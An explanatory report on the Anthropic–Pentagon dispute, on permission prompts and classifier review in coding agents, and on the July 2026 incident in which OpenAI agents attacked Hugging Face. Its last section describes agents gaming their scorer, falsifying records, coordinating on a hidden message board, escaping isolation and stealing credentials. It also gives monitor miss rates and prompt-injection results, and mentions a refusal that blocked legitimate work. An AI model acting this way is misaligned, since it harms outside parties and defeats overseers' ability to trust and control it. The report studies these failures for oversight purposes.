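The government's case rests on democratic authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Amodei. Congress had the power to ban autonomous weapons and had not done so.

Government officials also have a good answer to the point about reliability. The department tests each Claude model before using it, and knows more about battle than a software company does. It might reasonably prefer an imperfect autonomous weapon to a remotely controlled one that stops working when the enemy jams its radio link.

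Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, gave the most troubling example of a supplier's veto. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, Anthropic proposed a bad arrangement, because nobody should have to call a supplier during an attack. The court found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought a part in operational decisions. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that no private company should have a part in them.

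Anthropic can reply that declining to sell a product for one purpose is different from deciding how the military fights. Elected authorities decide what the military may lawfully do, but that does not oblige every company to help. The department was free to buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. He also claimed no special knowledge of war, writing in a January email that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave".

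That makes Anthropic's case stronger on weapons, where it knows how its own product fails, than on surveillance, where it put its own view of civil liberties ahead of what the law allowed. But even a company with a mistaken view is free to turn down business. If each side could refuse the other's terms, the dispute should have ended with Anthropic losing the contract.

A defender of the government could object that losing a supplier is hard once the military depends on it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Donald Trump, makes the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to replace such a supplier, and to plan the replacement carefully, but it does not explain why the Treasury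 should also stop using Claude.

### The government's reprisals

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power, to choose between the military and Anthropic.

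The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in fear or confusion, and that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile and as an "unacceptable national security threat". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found it hard to reconcile the email with the memo. By April, White House officials were discussing with Anthropic how the government could use its new Mythos model.

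### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". Anthropic had just lost its contract for demanding what sounded like the same terms.

OpenAI agreed to weaker wording, which allowed use for "all lawful purposes". The part of the contract that OpenAI published bars the military from using the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack, so this clause adds little to what the department already prohibited. Responsibility is also a looser standard than control, because a commander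 can be responsible for an attack on a target that he neither chose nor saw.

OpenAI put more weight on technical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, the company would keep control of its safety software, and employees with security clearance would stay involved. OpenAI argued that these measures protected people better than Anthropic's earlier contract, which relied mainly on usage rules. It also argued that keeping its models off devices would prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons. This restriction makes such use harder, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for any drone with a working connection.

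OpenAI's deal quickly drew criticism. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but later apologised for the memo's tone. Altman conceded that the hurried deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

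In July OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", in principles quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That statement omits the condition in the published clause. Unless OpenAI has since changed the clause, it is promising the public more than its contract guarantees.

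### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

OpenAI was right that Anthropic's protection consisted mostly of written rules. According to the district court's order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the military and could not directly see how the department used Claude. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the department and its cloud providers test and then run. From then on, Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The military version does include software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything.

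If the department had broken the agreement by putting Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then have gone to court or refused to supply the next model, but the old one would have kept running.

A supplier has more influence before delivery, because it can train a model to refuse certain tasks. Trained refusals are a crude way to enforce a contract, because a model asked to rank a list of vehicles as targets may have no way to tell a training exercise from an attack. They can also block legitimate work. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

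OpenAI's arrangement gives it more influence after delivery, through its safety software and staff. But a military customer has more reason to fear interference from a supplier that is better able to enforce its limits. The arrangement is closer to the danger Michael described in his memo, that a supplier could disable or alter a model during a military operation. The government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could do this once the company had explained how its models worked.

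### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. Lin blocked the government's measures in a preliminary ruling on 26 March and gave her main decision in August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law and ruled for the Pentagon in September.

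| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes. The law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary | No. A reasonable fear that the product could let the military down is enough |
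| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The court rejected Anthropic's claim |
| Result | The government-wide ban, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the designation under this law are unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude and stop contractors using it in their Pentagon work |

Lin stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked but could not make a public example of a critic. The government conceded before her that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was its claim that it could not trust the company.

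According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the risk under the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks. Katsas looked mainly at what Anthropic could build into its next model, while Lin had looked mainly at what it could do to a model already in use.

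The law firm Steptoe reports in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at a government agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin's account of what appear to be the same events is much milder. She found that Anthropic had resolved the trouble at the public health agency, that one of its executives had questioned an operation without trying to stop it, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

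The majority's reading could apply to other frontier companies too, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling could also be read more narrowly, because it concerned a supplier already in open dispute with the department over what its model could do. But a company deciding whether to build a refusal into a military model must now consider that a court may treat its ability to do so as a security risk.

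### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the threats frontier models pose to the world, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

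The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided the petition. Samuel Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

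Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return as a customer. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic has kept both of its limits, but they do not apply to the suppliers that replace it.

Other parts of the government can still buy from Anthropic. By 1 December the company was offering its Claude Mythos 5.2 model to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The model finds software flaws and drafts fixes, and people who know the systems must confirm each flaw and approve its fix.

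## Permission prompts and other designs that keep a person in the loop

The Pentagon dispute was about whether a person must approve each attack. People who use AI agents for programming and browsing make smaller decisions of the same kind all day, because the agents stop to ask for permission. These permission prompts keep a human in the loop only if the human reads them. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped relying on them by default in its coding agent, Claude Code, after finding that users approved nearly everything.

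### What an agent may do without asking

A coding agent reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands on the user's computer. A browsing agent visits websites, fills in forms and makes bookings. Both can take some actions without approval, need approval for others and are forbidden from taking the rest.

Claude Code lets users write rules for what the agent may do. A programmer might allow it to run tests, require it to ask before publishing code, and forbid it to touch the company's cloud account. Claude Code checks the rules that forbid actions first, then those that require asking, then those that allow actions, so a narrow permission can never override a broad ban. Anthropic stresses that the surrounding program enforces these rules, not the AI model. Instructions typed to the model can change what it tries to do, but not what the program allows.

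If no rule covers an action, what happens depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In Manual mode, the agent must ask before doing anything except reading files. Another mode skips nearly every check, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. Auto mode falls between these two, with a second AI model, the classifier, reviewing actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sessions that a person starts at a terminal in recent versions of Claude Code begin in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode.

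In the standard setting described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside the project folder but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the internet.

OpenAI has replaced its earlier browsing product, ChatGPT agent, with ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser running on OpenAI's computers. Users of this cloud browser give two kinds of permission. The first is for visiting a site, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that ChatGPT asks for it each time by default. The second is for actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that permission for a site does not cover these actions.

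| Product and setting | Goes ahead without asking | Asks the user first | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Reading files | Most edits, commands and internet use | Whatever the user's rules forbid |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reading, edits inside the project, and other actions that the classifier passes | Actions the user has marked "ask", and further actions after repeated blocks | Whatever the user's rules forbid, and actions the classifier judges dangerous, such as sending secrets to outsiders |
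| Codex, standard setting | Reading, edits and commands inside the project folder | Edits elsewhere, internet use, and destructive actions in connected apps | Whatever the user or employer has ruled out |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, default | Browsing on sites the user has allowed | New sites, and consequential actions such as payments | Sites the user has blocked |

A boundary based on where the AI acts is easy to enforce and predict, but it only roughly matches how harmful an action is. For example, Codex can ruin a week's work inside the project folder without asking, but it must ask before downloading a harmless file. A boundary based on consequences is closer to what users care about, but in these products another AI model usually has to judge those consequences.

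### Limits that do not depend on a prompt

The project folder in Codex is part of a sandbox, a closed-off area enforced by the computer's operating system. The sandbox removes most of the need for permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Codex has a setting that turns the sandbox off, but OpenAI's own configuration, shown in *Running Codex safely*, does not allow employees to use it.

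Spending limits work in a similar way. Claude Code can stop an unattended run once the AI model's computing charges reach a set amount. This limit does not cover anything the agent buys. A payment card with a low limit can cap those purchases, and the agent cannot raise the card's limit.

Other controls help after an agent has acted. Codex can log what the agent did, what the result was, and whether a person or a setting approved it, but this logging is off by default. A log doesn't prevent anything, but an employer can use it to find out why a database was deleted and whether the person who approved the action could have known that would happen.

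Undo is more useful to programmers than to most people because programmers already save successive versions of their work. OpenAI advises them to save often, and by default Codex cannot write to the folder that holds the saved versions. But nobody can undo a leaked password or an email that a customer has read. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8 per cent of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. If a product could reliably recognise such actions, it could ask for permission only before taking them.

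Users can also stop an agent in the middle of a task. In Claude Code, refusing a request without comment ends the agent's turn, while refusing with a reason lets it continue and try something else. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, a user can take over the controls, but a MacStories reviewer sometimes couldn't do so because the interface had frozen.

### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic first reported, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

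A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of it too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which isn't subject to fatigue, approved 99.1 per cent of the requests it received. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they do read those. But plans are easier to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because she wants a different design.

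Many Claude Code users avoid its permission prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent had either switched the checks off at some point or told the program not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The best evidence on permission prompts comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent among testers who met the command early in a session to about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval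 fatigue.

The testers had little to lose, since neither the code nor the computers were theirs. People guarding their own work would probably do better than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also had a product to promote, and it published the results in that product's announcement. Still, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even before fatigue set in.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, and jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises the main figures:

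| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| How often the user interrupts the agent | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

New users are people with fewer than 50 sessions in the first row and about 10 in the second. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the rate of automatic approval is above 40 per cent. A turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user.

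The two rows are consistent if experienced users have moved from approving each step (in the loop) to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong (on the loop). A beginner who approves every step has less reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next step instead. The figures do not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments. They also do not show that experience caused the change, since people who dislike giving up control may have stopped using the product before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that part of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect users adjusting the settings to their taste.

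### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and hospitals long before coding agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of one's own judgement. It can make people overlook a problem that the system has not flagged, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to fly a simulated aircraft while watching its gauges. Half had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right, and half had only the gauges. Students with the computer noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. Many students with the computer also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though the gauges contradicted it.

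Experience makes people less likely to accept wrong suggestions from an AI system, but they still accept some. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced group classified 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

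These large effects come from studies designed to provoke errors. In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled studies of computer advice to clinicians and found a smaller effect. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones is at least as rare, and a programmer reviewing commands also has her own work to do.

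Training is a weak remedy for automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Reducing the number of decisions people must make is more promising.

### Letting a classifier approve most actions

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. A classifier reviews commands, internet use and most other actions, deciding whether the user has authorised each one and how much damage it could do. In the version Anthropic's engineers first described, the classifier makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to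 make a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is notified and usually tries a safer one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and was about to publish it on a public website instead.

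OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, is optional and examines only requests to leave the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, it reviewed 720, each of which would have interrupted the user under manual approval. It rejected seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Both companies publish how often their reviewers fail to stop a harmful action. An "overeager" action is one that an agent means to be helpful but that goes beyond what its user authorised, such as deleting files it assumes are unwanted. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file.

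| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions by agents inside Anthropic | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
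| Codex Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections, in three categories of attack | 0.7% |

The last figure rises to 9.8 per cent when Trębacz and colleagues include more categories, such as destructive deletions, though they consider many of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant of these because it comes from actions agents really attempted. It is also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic found that in the cases the classifier missed, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

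Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. Its quick first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, but would have missed only 6.6 per cent of overeager actions. Anthropic chose the full classifier, which misses more overeager actions but interrupts people far less often.

In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have let through. If each command had needed approval from both, 943 of the 1,053 would have been stopped, only slightly more than the 937 that auto mode stopped alone.

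Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

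In a separate test of prompt injection, Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent even without any of auto mode's protection.

Both companies acknowledge limits. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Companies need other forms of monitoring for that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its engineers also called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

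Commercial interests also favour the change. At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25 per cent more units of code for review, and an agent that never waits for approval can work through the night. During such a session, nobody approves the agent's actions, and nobody supervises it until morning. The evidence supports replacing careless approval with a classifier, but it does not show that the classifier can replace a careful person where a mistake would be very serious.

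### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An agent takes 150 actions in a day, and one of them is harmful.

In the first design, every action triggers a prompt. The user is tired and catches 30 per cent of harmful actions, so the chance of stopping this one is 0.30.

In the second design, a classifier checks every action, and the user gets a prompt only for those it flags. It flags 90 per cent of harmful actions. The user now sees few prompts and catches 80 per cent of the harmful actions among them. Both steps have to succeed, so the chance of catching a harmful action is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

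If the classifier misses 17 per cent of harmful actions instead of 10, the chance falls to 0.83 × 0.80, or about 0.66. The classifier would have to miss 62.5 per cent for the second design to be as bad as the first.

False alarms do harm indirectly, by tiring the user. The table shows the results if her catch rate falls in a straight line from 80 per cent with hardly any prompts to 30 per cent with 150.

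| Harmful actions the classifier misses | Harmless actions it flags | Needless prompts a day | Harmful actions the user catches when asked | Chance of stopping the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 17% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 80% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 80% | 0.48 |
| 10% | 20% | 30 | 70% | 0.63 |
| 2% | 50% | 75 | 55% | 0.54 |
| No classifier | All | 149 | 30% | 0.30 |

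The classifier in the fifth row misses almost nothing, but it interrupts the user so often that she stops paying attention. As a result, it protects her less well than the classifier in the second row, which misses 17 per cent.

One harmful action a day is far too many for a useful product. If there were one every hundred days, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would raise about 60 false alarms for every harmful action it flagged. The user would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false, so 80 per cent looks optimistic.

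A third design leaves the user out. If the classifier blocks whatever it flags, the chance of stopping the harmful action is 0.90, because no user can approve it. But the classifier also blocks harmless actions that the user would have allowed. Auto mode is close to this design, which works there because false alarms are rare and the agent can usually find another way. The design would suit a hospital or a power station less well, because blocking a necessary action there can do harm.

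Even a 0.72 chance of catching each harmful action is modest protection. With one harmful action each working day, there is about an 81 per cent chance that at least one gets through in a five-day week. The sandbox, the card limit and the saved versions remain necessary because they limit the damage from actions that everybody missed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. An agent that ranks job candidates could count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent does not.

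The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, they must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
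- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

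These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields the Act lists as high-risk, including employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.

The second item on Article 14's list is the weakest, judging by the evidence on automation bias, because people can know about the bias and still have it. Article 14 does not set a test of what share of harmful decisions reviewers catch, but a regulator could rely on the word "effectively" to ask a company for that figure. The company could measure it by planting harmful decisions for reviewers to find, as Anthropic's contractor did and as airports do with images of weapons.

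### The overseer who takes the blame

A person who nominally oversees an automated system but has little real control over it can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A person assigned to supervise an automated system can stop paying attention. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors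 brought no charges against Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

Vasquez had real control in one sense, since she could have braked, so her case is less clear-cut than Elish's idea suggests. But Uber had assigned her to watch alone, for hours, a machine that rarely required her to step in, and psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

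The legal scholar Ben Green makes a broader version of the argument. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. Green argues that the policies make things worse, because officials can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. He would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

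Article 14 partly answers the objection by making the developer, rather than the person at the screen, responsible for the design. Article 26 also requires that this person have authority and support. An employer who gave one clerk 600 automated decisions an hour to confirm would have trouble showing that the clerk had either. But the Act does not settle whom a court or an employer will hold responsible for a particular mistake.

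Permission prompts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If a programmer approves a command that deletes a database, the log will show her approval but not that it was her ninetieth prompt that day. Anthropic now concedes that frequent prompts place the burden of review on users. If a classifier reviews commands instead, the first mistake is made by a system that the company built and can improve.

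## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's oversight of its agents

OpenAI lets customers have a second AI model review its coding agent's riskier actions. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of its own agents without that reviewer and with other safeguards deliberately switched off. Some of the agents broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered a week after the attack ended that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen warning signs since May.

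### What people at OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a technical report on 26 August. The table lists the agents' actions alongside what OpenAI says its people knew at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages on an internal service meant only to supply software, and reached the internet | An internal team noticed messages and some forbidden internet access |
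| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Responders traced an alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff found the takeover, repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert that OpenAI has reported |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | No alert that OpenAI has reported |
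| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure | Staff investigated an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

The responders on 27 June already knew that agents in the test were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the service. They repaired it and reported the flaw to its maker, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. An internal team had noticed such messages almost six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)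 concluded that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that its own agents were behind the break-in. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating the alert on the company's own network found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

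OpenAI was slow to stop the agents even after the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began shutting down the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of parts of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the main model's family by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

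### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI asked three outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

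Each agent had to break into a practice target through one particular flaw. Many of these tasks were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 include 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer they had not earned. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

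In its report, OpenAI gives a somewhat different explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters for human control because an agent that studies its examiner, rather than stealing answers as a shortcut, is working out how to deceive whoever checks it. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

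In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the other agents to cheat. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so a wish for a high score does not fully explain their behaviour. One of OpenAI's researchers suggested that the agents had carried over a habit of cooperation from training. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join, according to a passage of the report that a reader quoted on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

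About 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators read had also falsified some of those records. All the falsifications they found were small trials, and the agents always reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never people. This is only mildly reassuring, because people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

### Which controls failed

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they all shared a service that did, which was an obvious weakness in their isolation. After staff repaired and rebuilt the service, agents reached the internet again in less than two days. They used flaws that nobody had known about, which partly excuses OpenAI. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws, so it had reason to expect that they might find some in the test environment.

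OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used them mainly on coding agents inside the company and not on research tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI had switched off the software that blocks dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. That is a sensible reason to stop blocking actions but not to stop monitoring them, since monitoring without intervening would not have changed the test result.

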